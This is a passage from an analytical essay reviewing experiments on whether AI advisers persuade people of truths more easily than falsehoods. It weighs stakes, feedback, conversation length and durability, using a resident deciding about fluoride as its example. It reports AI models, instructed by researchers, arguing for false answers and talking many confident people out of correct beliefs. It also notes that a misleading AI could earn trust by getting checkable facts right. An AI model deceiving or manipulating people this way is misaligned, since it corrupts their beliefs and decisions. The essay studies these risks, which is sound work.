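A fairer test would compare people who disagree with the adviser and are equally confident, some of whom are right and some wrong. Four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) came fairly close to this.

The researchers wrote 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two options. One question is about when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its day 10 size. The options are day 5 and day 9, and day 9 is correct. In a trial run, students got 47% of the questions right on average, so accuracy had about as much room to rise as to fall.

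Each participant answered all 30 questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. They then discussed five questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again. The adviser argued for an answer the researchers had picked. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth, where some participants had a human adviser instead.

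The team mainly wanted to know how people respond to an adviser's track record. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the participant's group. The adviser supported the participant's first answer in half of those conversations and opposed it in the other half. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always opposed the participant's first answer.

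The confidence ratings determined which questions came up. The first four were ones the participant had answered most confidently, two of them correctly and two incorrectly. The fifth varied:

- In Experiments 1 and 2, it was a question the participant was very unsure about (average confidence just over 20%), because the researchers wanted persuasion to have its best chance of showing up. The participant's first answer was as likely to be right as wrong.
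- In Experiment 3, it was the question the participant was most confidently right about (95%), so the adviser always argued for a falsehood.
- In Experiment 4, it came from the same confident pool as the first four (90%), and the participant was again as likely to be right as wrong.

The main measure was persuader success, the share of conversations after which the person adopted the adviser's answer. The comparisons below cover only people who first disagreed with the adviser, because including people who already agreed made the quiz's compliance rates misleading.

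### The tests registered in advance

Jones and colleagues expected the AI to persuade more people when it argued for the truth, but in Experiment 1 it did not. On the final question, it persuaded 76% of people when it argued for the truth and 82% when it argued for a falsehood. With 120 people, a difference of this size could easily be chance. Confidence also moved further towards false answers (37 points) than towards true ones (29 points), but the difference was not significant.

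The team had also predicted that an adviser with a poor record would make people more wary and so give truth more of an advantage. The results were inconsistent. Measured by changes in confidence, the truth advantage was smaller with an adviser who had always been wrong than with one who had been right half the time. It was also smaller than with an adviser who had always been right, which was the opposite of the prediction. Because truth had no overall advantage, Jones and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons.

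Experiment 4 repeated the test with questions people were confident about, and this time true claims succeeded more often overall. Human persuaders succeeded 65% of the time with true claims and 33% with false ones. GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time with true claims and 63% with false ones, a gap just short of statistical significance (*p* = .06).

The gap in favor of truth was about twice as large for human persuaders as for the AI, but the difference between the two gaps was not significant either, so the data do not show that truth helps humans more. A rough calculation that treats the conversations as independent puts the underlying gap between zero and 30 points for the AI and between 15 and 49 points for the humans, and these ranges overlap considerably.

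When humans did the persuading, the gap between true and false claims also depended on what the persuader believed. The persuaders had answered the questions themselves before the researchers gave them a side. When they had to argue against their own answer, they succeeded 74% of the time with true claims and 26% with false ones. When they argued for their own answer, the figures were 56% and 43%, a difference that could be due to chance. This comparison was not planned, but it suggests that people are bad at defending claims they think are false. Some of truth's apparent advantage may therefore come from this weakness in persuaders rather than from listeners' ability to tell true claims from false ones.

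### When confident people were right

Most of the single comparisons were small, so Jones and colleagues also pooled conversations from all four experiments. They included only those in which the truth of the AI's claim was unrelated to its track record: each person's first conversation, before the AI had any record, and the final conversations in Experiments 1, 2 and 4. In the 677 pooled conversations where the person initially disagreed, the AI succeeded 81% of the time with true claims and 71% with false ones.

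This analysis was exploratory, and the overall gap is not very robust. In 12 of the conversations, the AI gave up the position it was supposed to defend. Without those conversations, the gap falls just short of statistical significance (*p* = .053).

A stronger pattern appeared when the researchers took initial confidence into account. The table shows the success rates that their statistical model predicts.

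| Confidence in first answer | AI argues for the truth | AI argues for a falsehood | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 1 point |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 17 points |

The people in the truth column started out wrong, and those in the falsehood column started out right. Greater confidence made the first group only slightly harder to persuade but the second group much harder, which is why truth had an advantage. The pattern became slightly stronger when the 12 conversations were removed. It also helps explain the conflicting results elsewhere. The rates were 82% for truth and 60% for falsehood in first conversations, which were about questions people felt sure of, but 81% and 78% in final conversations, many of which were about questions people were very unsure of.

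Confidence by itself was not a good guide to the truth. Of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong, so stubbornness among confident people doesn't explain why truth did better. Jones and colleagues think that people who were confident and right may have known more about the subject than those who were confident and wrong, which would have helped them spot bad arguments. An AI system used to label the transcripts found false statements in 94% of the conversations in which the persuading AI argued for a wrong answer, and in 7% of those in which it argued for a right one.

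Even so, the model predicts that the AI would talk 60% of people out of a correct answer that they held with 90% confidence. That is a lot for questions with demonstrable answers. Someone can work backwards from day 10 to see that the starter was half the size on day 9, and the AI did use mathematics more often when it argued for the truth. Nobody can check a claim about fluoride and child development in their head like this. If anything, it should be easier to persuade people of the truth on puzzles than on Ines's question.

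Ines also starts out undecided, and undecided people showed almost no truth advantage. The result is more reassuring for a toxicologist who already knows the evidence and wants to test her view against an AI.

### Does conversation help, or are true answers just more plausible?

Participants might choose true answers more often simply because those answers sound better, whatever anyone says in their favour. Experiment 3 could test this because some participants had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint telling them which answer was correct. The researchers compared results on the first four questions for participants who never learned whether their answers were right.

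| Form of advice | Success with true answers | Success with false answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 81% | 48% |
| Bare hint | 25% | 32% |

If true answers were inherently more plausible, they should have done better with hints too. Jones and colleagues suggest that discussion exposes contradictions and weak steps in an answer.

But the conversation figures have a problem, because the adviser in this experiment was either right on all four of these questions or wrong on all four. By the fourth question, it had already been right or wrong three times, so the 33-point gap may mix the effect of the current argument with the effect of earlier ones. On the first question, when the adviser had no record, the success rates were 65% for true claims and 59% for false ones, a gap that could easily be chance. The gap then grew with each question, as it would if people were losing faith in the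 bad adviser, although by the final question they relied on the two advisers about equally.

The first conversations in Experiments 1 and 2 did not have this problem, and in them the AI succeeded 84% of the time with true claims and 57% with false ones. So conversation probably favors true claims to some extent when people feel confident, but Experiment 3 is weaker evidence of this than its large gap suggests.

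It is also unclear whether truth itself causes the advantage. Both GPT models could answer the questions correctly when asked directly, so a true claim was nearly always the claim the AI would have made anyway. Jones and colleagues point out that an AI might just be more persuasive when it argues for its own default answer. In that case, the advantage would disappear, or even reverse, on any question the AI gets wrong. The human results provide some evidence against this explanation, because human persuaders did about as well with true claims they had first thought false (57%) as with true claims they had believed from the start (55%).

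### What does being persuaded tell you?

Success rates matter to Ines because of what they imply about her own changes of mind. Suppose an onlooker thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and then learns that an AI has persuaded someone of it. In the pooled data, the AI's persuasion succeeds 81% of the time when the claim is true and 71% of the time when it is false. The odds that the claim is true therefore rise from even to 81 to 71, a probability of about 53%.

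If the person isn't persuaded, the onlooker's probability that the claim is true falls to 40%, because the AI fails to persuade 19% of the time with true claims and 29% of the time with false ones. The table shows the same calculation for both kinds of adviser in Experiment 4.

| Adviser | Chance the claim is true if the person gives in | Chance the claim is true if the person holds out |
|---|---|---|
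| AI, all experiments pooled | 53% | 40% |
| AI, Experiment 4 | 55% | 37% |
| Human, Experiment 4 | 66% | 34% |

These figures are calculated from the reported success rates, so they carry all the uncertainty in those rates. They also assume that the adviser was equally likely to argue for either side, as it was for these questions.

Line 4 of the pessimist's argument is that being convinced is poor evidence of being right, and the first column largely supports this for AI advisers. To go from even odds to 90% confidence, the onlooker would need about 17 independent cases of people giving in to an AI, each as informative as the pooled average. With human advisers, four would be enough. One person's conversations with the same AI would not be independent, so she could not simply add them up.

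The second column is more encouraging. People rejected the AI's claims less often than they accepted them, but a rejection was better evidence of whether the claim was true. An onlooker who sees someone reject an AI's claim after hearing its case can be about 60% sure that the claim is false, compared with 53% sure that it is true if the person accepts it. With human advisers, rejection and acceptance were about equally strong evidence.

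How much can be learned from a person's reaction about whether the AI's claim is true depends on how confident she was beforehand. For someone who was 90% confident in the opposite answer, the model's predictions imply that the claim has a 56% chance of being true if the AI persuades her and a 37% chance if it doesn't. For someone who was 50% confident, the figures are 50% and 49%. If Ines reacts like the second person, she will learn little about fluoride from whether an AI that picks its side by coin toss persuades her.

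## Do quiz questions with small bonuses stand in for questions that matter?

Two complaints about the quiz are easy to confuse. One is that the stakes were so low that people had no reason to guard against bad advice. The other is that questions like the name of Darwin's ship are the wrong kind to ask, however much a right answer pays. If Liu and colleagues had offered £1,000 a question, they would have addressed only the first complaint.

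### What a right answer was worth

In Study 1, quiz takers got £5 for about half an hour's work. Fifty £10 bonuses went to the most accurate of the 708 people who had a persuader, and 25 went to the most accurate of the 180 who worked alone. About one in fourteen of those with a persuader therefore won a bonus, and the prize money averaged 71p per person in that group, or about 7p a question. An earlier version of the paper reports that participants' messages suggested they thought £10 was a significant bonus, which is believable, since it was twice their fee. But a quiz taker who didn't bother to argue about a question stood to lose very little money.

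Liu and colleagues accept that low stakes may have affected their results in either direction. Low stakes could make persuasion easier because changing one's mind about a quiz answer has almost no social consequences, which removes some of the usual reasons for holding on to a belief. These reasons, which they take from work by Kerem Oktar and Tania Lombrozo, are roughly that a person may think there is no fact to settle, that she knows more than the people who disagree with her, or that the belief is useful to her whether or not it is right.

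They cite Charles Taber and Milton Lodge's work on motivated scepticism in support of the opposite possibility, that low stakes prevent persuasion. Motivated scepticism is the habit of looking for flaws in arguments one dislikes. They do not explain how it would make people harder to persuade when little is at stake, and it seems more likely to protect the beliefs people care about most. A simpler reason is that someone with nothing to gain may not follow an argument closely enough to be persuaded.

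Both possibilities concern how far people move. Higher stakes would create a truth advantage only if they made people better at telling good arguments from bad ones, and that takes skill as well as effort. Suppose a share *s* of listeners examine an argument closely, while the rest respond in the same way whether its conclusion is true or false. Among the close examiners, arguments for true claims succeed with probability *a* and arguments for false ones with probability *b*. The truth advantage is then

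*s* × (*a* − *b*).

Higher stakes should raise *s*. If *a* − *b* is 10 percentage points, raising *s* from 50% to 70% increases the truth advantage from 5 points to 7. If *a* − *b* is zero, the truth advantage is zero no matter how many people attend closely.

### Does more money buy better reasoning?

Economists have long argued about whether people's reasoning errors in the laboratory would disappear if enough money were at stake. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Cognitive Biases* with 1,236 college students in Nairobi. Some students earned nothing for good answers, some earned standard laboratory payments, and others could earn a hundred times the standard amount, which was more than a month's income.

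The tasks covered four well-known errors: ignoring how common something is (base-rate neglect), making an estimate too close to a number one has just seen (anchoring), failing to think through what would follow in a situation that has not yet arisen, and settling for the first answer that comes to mind.

With very high stakes, students took 40% longer to answer, but their performance improved only slightly or not at all. The money did not come close to removing the error in any of the tasks. Experts whom Enke and colleagues had asked to predict the results expected larger improvements.

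If this carries over to persuasion, a large bonus would raise *s* and leave *a* − *b* about the same. Some of the puzzles that Jones and colleagues used are a partial exception, because they have a tempting, intuitive wrong answer and the largest improvements came from students relying less on intuition. In the sourdough question, "day 5" comes to mind quickly because it is half of day 10. High stakes might help a few more people resist an AI that argues for day 5, but they would be less help to someone who has forgotten the name of Darwin's ship.

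The Nairobi students had no adviser, so the experiment tests the effect of stakes on persuasion only indirectly. Paying for right answers also increases effort only within the task. Ines would put some of her extra effort into asking colleagues and reading published studies outside the conversation, which could help her reach the truth even if thinking harder alone does not.

### When agreeing costs money

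Another way to raise the stakes is to ask people to act on what they have heard. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the retitled version of the comparison with skilled humans mentioned earlier, did this in the last of its four studies. Participants chatted for about ten minutes with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, then chose how to split a £1 bonus between themselves and Save the Children. A control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic.

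The canvassers had an advantage in experience, since their firm had raised over £800,000 for this charity between 2016 and 2023. But they increased donations by 6.6p per person over the control group, while the AI increased them by 21.3p. The AI persuaded somewhat more people to give, and its donors gave more on average.

This result counts against the idea that people go along with an AI only when agreeing is free. It doesn't measure the truth advantage, because every persuader argued for giving. To measure that, the researchers would have needed a second group whose AI argued against giving, and a fact that made one side right. They were studying who persuades best, so they had no reason to include either.

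A pound is not much either, and Hackenburg and colleagues call the decision low-stakes. About four and a half months later, they gave the same people another £1 and the same choice, and could no longer detect any effect of the earlier conversation. They also cite work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were unrelated. So a change in what Ines says she believes about fluoride might not change her vote.

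Their other three studies measured opinions about British policies, and participants lost nothing by changing their minds. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 but was still detectable. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting this long is hard to explain by inattention or politeness to the researchers. At least some of the persuasion in these low-stakes conversations seems to have been real.

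### Facts, forecasts, finance and conspiracies

The second complaint is about the questions. Liu and colleagues used several kinds, all with two possible answers. One set had invented options, and they called these "illusion" questions after the Moses illusion, in which people overlook a wrong name planted in a question. Many of the invented options are silly, such as "Lassie Armstrong" for the first person on the moon, which helps explain why people working alone did so well.

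The table separates the results by question type. Only some of its figures come directly from the paper. The rest follow from the overall averages and the averages for trivia and invented options, because on average a third of each person's questions came from each set.

| Questions | Persuader | Right when working alone | Right when right answer argued | Right when wrong answer argued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
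| Trivia and invented options | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80% | 94% | 60% |
| Forecasts | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51% | 59% | 45% |
| Trivia and invented options | DeepSeek v3 | 80% | 92% | 65% |
| Finance and conspiracies | DeepSeek v3 | 66% | 67% | 43% |

The figures for forecasts and for finance and conspiracies could easily be wrong by several points. The DeepSeek rows also assume that people working alone in Study 2 did as well on trivia and invented options as those in Study 1.

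The finance and conspiracy questions were meant to be closer to everyday life. On these, DeepSeek's honest arguments hardly improved accuracy, while its dishonest ones lowered it by about 23 percentage points. The difference between how far accuracy could rise and how far it could fall does not explain this, since honest arguments produced almost none of the possible gain and dishonest ones produced about a third of the possible loss. The two effects would have been equal only if people working alone had got about 55% of these questions right. That would imply about 85% on the trivia and invented options, well above the 80% in Study 1.

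One possible reason is that several of the true statements sound false. For example, the United States government paid the Dalai Lama a six-figure salary in the 1960s, but an adviser who calls this a myth may sound more sensible than one who insists it is true. If this guess is right, the result is specific to surprising truths. When Costello and colleagues let people choose conspiracy theories they were unsure about, persuasion was close to symmetric.

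### How a forecast got its "correct" side

The forecasts are the closest thing in the quiz to open questions, because nobody knew the answers when the quiz was run. The team recorded each figure on 27 January 2025, ran the quiz on 10 February and looked up the outcomes on 24 February. Because "truthful" meant agreeing with the earlier trend, truthful persuaders steered people towards the wrong outcome on four of the 18 forecasts.

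Claude was instructed to treat the outcome it thought most likely as correct, with the trend as information, so it could have argued against the trend while trying to be honest. Liu and colleagues checked for this by having a model classify which way each persuader had argued, and Claude's lead over the human persuaders remained.

People working alone got about half the forecasts right, so accuracy had about as much room to rise as to fall. Claude raised it by about 8 points and lowered it by about 6, and the gap between those two effects is well within the error of the calculation. This looks like symmetric persuasion on a fairly open question.

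But some of these forecasts were close to coin tosses. One was whether the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' share prices, would close higher in two weeks. Neither side had good evidence on this, so even a perfect judge of arguments would have shown almost no truth advantage. Others, such as whether Mike Johnson would still be Speaker of the House of Representatives, were much more predictable. For an open question, a fairer test would be whether people follow the side the available evidence supports, even when events later go the other way. The trend is a crude indicator of which side that is.

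People were at least easier to persuade when they had to guess. By the same kind of calculation, they agreed with Claude about 57% of the time when it argued against a trend, compared with 40% when it argued against a known fact. Liu and colleagues had expected something like this, because someone who already knows a fact can use it to reject an argument. Ines's question has a factual answer, but she cannot recall it, so in this respect she is closer to the forecasters.

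### What a quiz question leaves out

A quiz taker who doesn't remember that Darwin sailed on the Beagle won't work it out by discussing it for longer. Jones and colleagues wrote better questions in this respect. Of their 30, 15 were about physics, six about probability and four about logic, and a listener could at least try to reason her way to those answers. The true answer had an advantage on such questions when people started out confident.

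Ines's question has many more parts. She has to ask whether the studies measured children at her town's dose or at much higher ones, whether they allowed for differences in family income, and whether the better studies agree with the worse ones. Each part gives her another chance to notice that a false conclusion doesn't fit the evidence.

Suppose each point she examines has a 20% chance of making her reject a false conclusion and a 10% chance of making her reject a true one (these numbers are invented). If she gives up a conclusion at the first failure, the chances that she keeps it are as follows.

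| Points examined | True conclusion survives | False conclusion survives | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 59% | 33% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 35% | 11% | 3.2 |

A very small advantage on each point becomes a large one after ten points, though most true conclusions are rejected too. A two-minute chat about one fact would show only the small advantage in the top row. This growth over many points is probably the best reason to expect more from reflection than from a quiz.

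The calculation assumes that the points are independent and that Ines picks them. An AI could mislead her by bringing up the points on which its case looks good and leaving her to find the others. The calculation also assumes that she is more likely to doubt a false conclusion than a true one. If she were equally likely to doubt either, examining a hundred points would give truth no advantage.

There is some sign that false positions are hard to keep up. Jones and colleagues publish a conversation to illustrate that an adviser could struggle to defend some wrong answers coherently. In another conversation, a human adviser used mistaken reasoning to argue for the right answer and won the participant over. This counts as a success for the truth in the quiz format, but on a question with many parts, the bad reasoning might lead the participant to a wrong conclusion at the next step.

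Quiz questions also leave out the social consequences of an answer. Some of Ines's allies on the council campaigned against fluoride, and she may lose their support if she concludes that it is harmless. Liu and colleagues chose finance and conspiracies partly because people may care about looking competent on these subjects or tie them to their identity, but anonymous quiz takers still didn't risk losing allies over their answers.

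Social pressure of this sort makes a person harder to persuade of whatever her group rejects. It helps truth only if the group tends to be right. Let *g* be the chance that her group holds the true view, and let loyalty take *d* points off any persuasion away from the group's view. Persuasion towards truth then loses *d* × (1 − *g*) points on average, and persuasion towards falsehood loses *d* × *g*. The truth advantage changes by

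*d* × (2*g* − 1).

If the group is right 70% of the time and loyalty to it lowers persuasion by 10 points, the net gain for true answers is 4 points. If the group is right half the time, there is no net gain, though everyone in the group has become harder to persuade. If the group is usually wrong, loyalty would favor false answers.

### Questions with no answer key

Suppose Ines concludes that fluoride is safe at this dose and prevents some tooth decay. She still has to decide whether a council should be allowed to add it to the water of people who object. Experimenters can't assign an AI to the "correct" side of that question, so they can't directly measure a truth advantage on it.

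The policy experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues come closer to such questions, because opinions about policy mix facts with values. The AI moved people by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, so their politics evidently did not prevent them from changing their minds. Of those who had opposed the position the AI argued for, 48% ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of opponents who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

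These conversations had no answer key, but the researchers could still check individual factual claims. The AI made about 37 of them per conversation. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

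The study did not vary accuracy at random, so some other difference between the persuaders may explain these associations. The accuracy of a claim also doesn't establish whether the conclusion is sound, since people defend good policies with false statistics. Even so, the pattern resembles symmetric persuasion on subjects people argue about in real life. The study also casts doubt on the idea that words of extreme certainty explain AI's persuasiveness, because its AI systems used fewer such words than the humans did but persuaded more people.

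There is less evidence on purely moral questions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Landes, Francis and Everett, *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, as showing that AI can change people's moral stance, but this finding is again only about whether people change their views.

Researchers could still measure how much people's conclusions depend on the AI's assigned side. This measure, *D*, is the share of people who accept a claim after the AI argues for it minus the share who accept it after the AI argues against it. If a coin toss decides the side, average accuracy cannot exceed 1 − *D*/2, whichever answer is true. On Claude's trivia and invented-option questions, *D* was 94% − 60%, or 34 points, so accuracy could be at most 83%. It averaged 77%. Calculating this limit doesn't require knowing the right answer, so the limit would also apply to a moral question,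 provided the question has a right answer.

### What two views of value make of this

A realist about values thinks some answers to moral questions are right whatever anyone would conclude about them. For her, the fluoride dispute has a right answer in roughly the way the dose question does, and the factual experiments are evidence from a related subject. She can ask whether people are better at recognising moral truths than truths about history or physics. If she thinks they recognise both by weighing arguments, symmetric persuasion on facts should worry her. If she thinks careful people can see that some things are wrong without weighing arguments, she has a reason to treat morality differently, but she still needs evidence that they can do this after hearing a skilled argument for the other side.

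On the alternative view that Carlsmith examined, the right values for a person are those she would endorse after ideal reflection. An AI could then lead Ines astray only by leading her away from what better reflection would have produced, since no truth about her values exists independently of her reflection. Suppose one AI would bring her to put consent first and another would bring her to put public health first. Someone who holds this view must say either that one of the conversations was poor reflection, or that both were good reflection and no single answer is right for her. A large *D* would show that this problem is real, but not which reply is correct.

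Factual experiments still bear on this view in one respect, because most accounts of ideal reflection require the person to have her facts right. If an AI persuades Ines that fluoride is a waste product that no other town uses, and her views about consent shift as a result, she has moved away from her ideal whichever values she ends up with. So an AI that can plant false beliefs as easily as true ones can corrupt reflection on values by giving it false premises, and this can count as a mistake on both views.

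### Does symmetry on facts make symmetry on values more likely?

The pessimist can argue that if listeners cannot tell good arguments from bad ones on factual questions, they should do no better on questions about values. Truth should have its greatest advantage on factual questions, because there is evidence and people agree on how to check the answers, whereas no record can settle a question about values.

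This argument has some force for the physics and logic puzzles, which listeners could have solved by thinking. It is weaker for trivia. Anyone can look up the name of Darwin's ship, but Liu and colleagues did not let the quiz takers use reference books, and the quiz takers had nothing in the conversation to test the AI's claims against. Ines has more ways to test a claim about values. She can ask whether a principle fits her other judgments, and whether she would accept it if she were one of the people who objected.

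Suppose a resident believes that a council should never put anything in the water without everyone's consent. An AI reminds her that the town already adds chlorine, which she has never minded. This reveals a contradiction in her views that no quiz question could have revealed. She could resolve it by giving up the principle, objecting to chlorine, or deciding that killing germs in water differs from treating the people who drink it. An AI defending one side can present whichever resolution favors that side as the obvious one.

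A more optimistic reply is that people may have better grounds for confidence about their own values than about trivia. Ines has spent decades finding out what she regrets and resents. In the AI experiments, the only good evidence of a truth advantage came from people who were already confident. Jones and colleagues think this may be because those who were confident and right had more knowledge to draw on. If Ines knows her own values as well as a toxicologist knows toxicology, she may resist bad arguments about them more than good ones.

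How much her familiarity with her own feelings helps depends on which view of value is right. If her values are whatever she would endorse on reflection, a lifetime of her own reactions is evidence about them. If realism is right, that familiarity is less reassuring, because many people who knew their own feelings well were still sure of moral views she would now call badly wrong. Researchers could check confident answers to the factual puzzles, and almost half were wrong, but nobody can check moral confidence the same way.

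The reply also applies best to the questions on which people need the least help. Someone who is sure that cruelty is wrong is unlikely to spend six weeks discussing it with an AI. People have such conversations about questions on which their values conflict, as consent and public health do for Ines, and she has little settled confidence there to protect her. If values behave like the factual puzzles, a good argument for the wrong side of those questions would be about as persuasive as one for the right side.

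## Would the results change if people reflected for weeks instead of minutes?

The conversations in these experiments were short. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, they lasted 1.2 minutes on average and contained about six messages, although participants could have talked for five minutes. Liu and colleagues gave their quiz takers two to three minutes per question, and Costello and colleagues allowed at most ten messages. If Ines spends an hour on fluoride every evening for six weeks, she will talk with her AI for about 2,000 times as long as the average conversation in that first experiment.

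Some participants chose to talk longer than others, but comparing them gives little evidence of what more time would do. In Experiment 2, Jones and colleagues found that the AI was slightly less persuasive in conversations with more messages. In Experiments 3 and 4, length made no detectable difference. People who already doubt an argument may keep asking about it, so resistance could just as easily cause a long conversation as result from one. Following the same people over several questions is more useful.

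### Ten questions with the same adviser

Liu and colleagues checked whether persuasion weakened over the course of the quiz. With each further question, compliance with Claude's false arguments fell by 1.58 percentage points. Compliance with its true arguments fell by only 0.45 points, which could be due to chance. DeepSeek's figures were similar, at 1.29 and 0.43 points. Human persuaders did not become significantly less persuasive with either true or false arguments.

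The table combines these slopes with Claude's average effects on accuracy to give a rough estimate of how the truth advantage changed, assuming a steady decline.

| Claude's estimated effect on accuracy | Question 1 | Question 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Arguing for the right answer | +14 points | +10 points |
| Arguing for the wrong answer | −22 points | −8 points |
| Truth advantage | −8 points | +2 points |

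Nobody has run the quiz for long enough to find out whether a gain of ten points in half an hour would continue. If it did, that would be very good news for Ines. On the same trend, Claude's false arguments would lose all influence after about five more questions, while its true ones would keep theirs for about 20. But the influence of false arguments could just as well level off.

The analysis was also exploratory, and Liu and colleagues do not report a test of whether compliance with false arguments fell faster than compliance with true ones. Calculated from their other statistics, the difference between the two slopes is a little over twice its standard error for Claude and a little under twice for DeepSeek, which is moderate evidence that the slopes differ.

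They suggest two explanations for the decline. People may have grown tired of how the AI systems wrote. An AI used to code the chats found more repetitive phrasing from Claude and DeepSeek than from the human persuaders. People may also have noticed that the AI was arguing for wrong answers. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer that Claude argued against, their overall compliance dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%. With DeepSeek, it dropped from 67.0% to 57.4%, and with human persuaders it hardly changed.

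Overall compliance includes true arguments as well as false ones, so this drop could mean that people learned to recognize the AI's false arguments or that they became harder to persuade of anything. People who can confidently resist a false argument may also know more than other quiz takers, and so comply less with false arguments throughout.

### Learning to discount a bad adviser

Jones and colleagues studied the same kind of learning more directly by having an AI adviser build up a good, mixed or bad record over four conversations before opposing the participant in the fifth. Only some participants received outcome feedback, meaning they learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how often the AI persuaded participants in the fifth conversation.

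| Final question | Outcome feedback | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person very unsure (Experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Person very unsure (Experiment 2) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Person confident and right (Experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Person confident and right (Experiment 3) | No | 38% | – | 48% |

People who received feedback relied much less on an adviser that had always been wrong, but the adviser's record made no detectable difference to how much people relied on it without feedback. Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times, so their participants may have differed, but Experiment 3 assigned feedback at random and produced the same pattern.

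In Experiment 3, the adviser's final argument was always for a falsehood. Feedback cut the bad adviser's success rate from 48% to 21% but raised the good adviser's from 38% to 67%. Two thirds of the people who had seen the AI proved right four times then let it talk them out of a correct answer they had been sure of. Averaged over the two advisers, false arguments succeeded about 44% of the time with feedback and 43% without. Feedback protects people only if advisers that have been right so far tend to stay right.

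Trust started high, though the team had expected people to start out wary and gain trust as the adviser proved accurate. In the first conversation of Experiment 4, GPT-5 won over 83% of the people who disagreed with it. After four correct conversations, it won over 90%, but the increase could be chance. A fairer comparison, adjusted for how often the AI argued for the truth, showed a rise from 74% to 90%, but even this was not robust. Jones and colleagues conclude that people lose trust in AI advisers when they see evidence of mistakes, and gain little trust when the advisers prove accurate.

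People sometimes noticed that an adviser was bad. Even without feedback, participants in Experiment 2 said the always-right adviser had made fewer incorrect statements than the other two, yet they relied on all three equally. In Experiment 1, where participants got feedback, they rated the always-wrong adviser's reliability 2.5 out of 7, but 61% still adopted its final answer. They also couldn't tell whether it had made honest mistakes or was following instructions to mislead them.

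### Questions that never receive an answer

Nobody will tell Ines whether her AI was right about fluoride. If the dose does harm children, the harm might appear years later as slightly lower test scores, which many other things also affect. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback in real life is often late or hard to interpret, and that some historical, personal and political questions never get a decisive answer. It isn't even clear what feedback on the question of consent would look like.

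More time does not make up for never learning whether the AI was right. Suppose Ines thinks it equally likely that her AI is right 90% of the time or 50% of the time. Each time she learns that it was right, the odds in favour of the 90% figure rise by a factor of 1.8, so five correct answers in a row would take them from 1:1 to about 19:1. If she never learns whether it was right, and its arguments would sound equally good at either level of accuracy, the odds stay at 1:1 however many conversations she has.

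She could build a track record for the AI by asking it smaller questions that she can settle. For example, she could ask what dose the town uses and then check the water company's figures. An AI that gets such things right probably deserves more trust on the rest, if its errors are honest. But an AI with a reason to mislead her would be careful to get the facts she can check right. In Experiment 3, the good adviser's success rate was 67% with feedback and 38% without, which suggests how much a misleading AI could gain this way.

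### Can both results be right?

Liu and colleagues do not mention any feedback during their quiz, and participants saw the correct answers only at the end. Yet these participants became more resistant to false arguments, while participants in Experiment 2 did not become warier of a bad adviser.

Sample size may explain part of the conflict. Claude's decline amounts to a fall of about six points in compliance with false arguments over four questions. Experiment 2 divided 128 participants among three kinds of adviser and could easily have missed a change that small.

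A more interesting difference is how much people already knew. Quiz takers working alone got 70% of the questions right in one study and 75% in the other, so when the AI contradicted them, it was usually wrong. Their own knowledge could serve as a kind of feedback. But in Experiment 2, participants had been right on only two of the first four questions, and every adviser contradicted them on two, so someone who trusted her own answers would have seen the good and bad advisers contradict her equally often.

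This difference matters because people could have improved in the quiz without getting any better at judging arguments. Suppose that with each question they became *r* percentage points less willing to give up their own first answer, however good the argument against it. In the DeepSeek study, a false argument contradicted the 75% or so who would have answered correctly, and a true one contradicted the other 25%. Compliance would then fall by 0.75*r* points per question for false arguments and 0.25*r* for true ones, a ratio of 3. The observed declines of 1.29 and 0.43 points have exactly that ratio, though the exact match is partly luck because both figures are uncertain. For Claude, the same reasoning predicts a ratio of about 2.3 and the observed ratio was 3.5, a difference well within the margin of error.

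So growing stubbornness could account for the whole pattern. It would still have made the quiz takers more accurate, because most of them were right to begin with. Among people who are right only half the time, as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, it would lead them to keep as many wrong answers as right ones. Ines starts out undecided, so she has no first answer to stick to. If she has a slight leaning, becoming stubborn about it would help her only if it was correct.

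Compliance with human persuaders held steady, which stubbornness alone doesn't explain, so something about the AI systems seems to have put people off over time. Merely believing they were talking to an AI probably wasn't the cause, because about half of those with a human partner believed this too, and Liu and colleagues found no significant decline in compliance among them. However, that comparison had little statistical power.

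### How much persuasion survives a month or two

If Ines's change of mind fades within a week, it may not affect her vote. The best-known evidence that AI persuasion can last is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), in which an AI argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the reduction was just as large two months later.

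Other follow-ups have found more fading. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with an AI for about nine minutes on average. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on their attitudes remained. The AI's effect in the policy experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues faded further, to 14% of its original size, but by then the effects of the human persuaders were no longer detectable. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) compared a corrective AI dialogue with a textbook passage. The dialogue worked better at first. Two months later its lead had shrunk, but both groups were still doing better than a control group.

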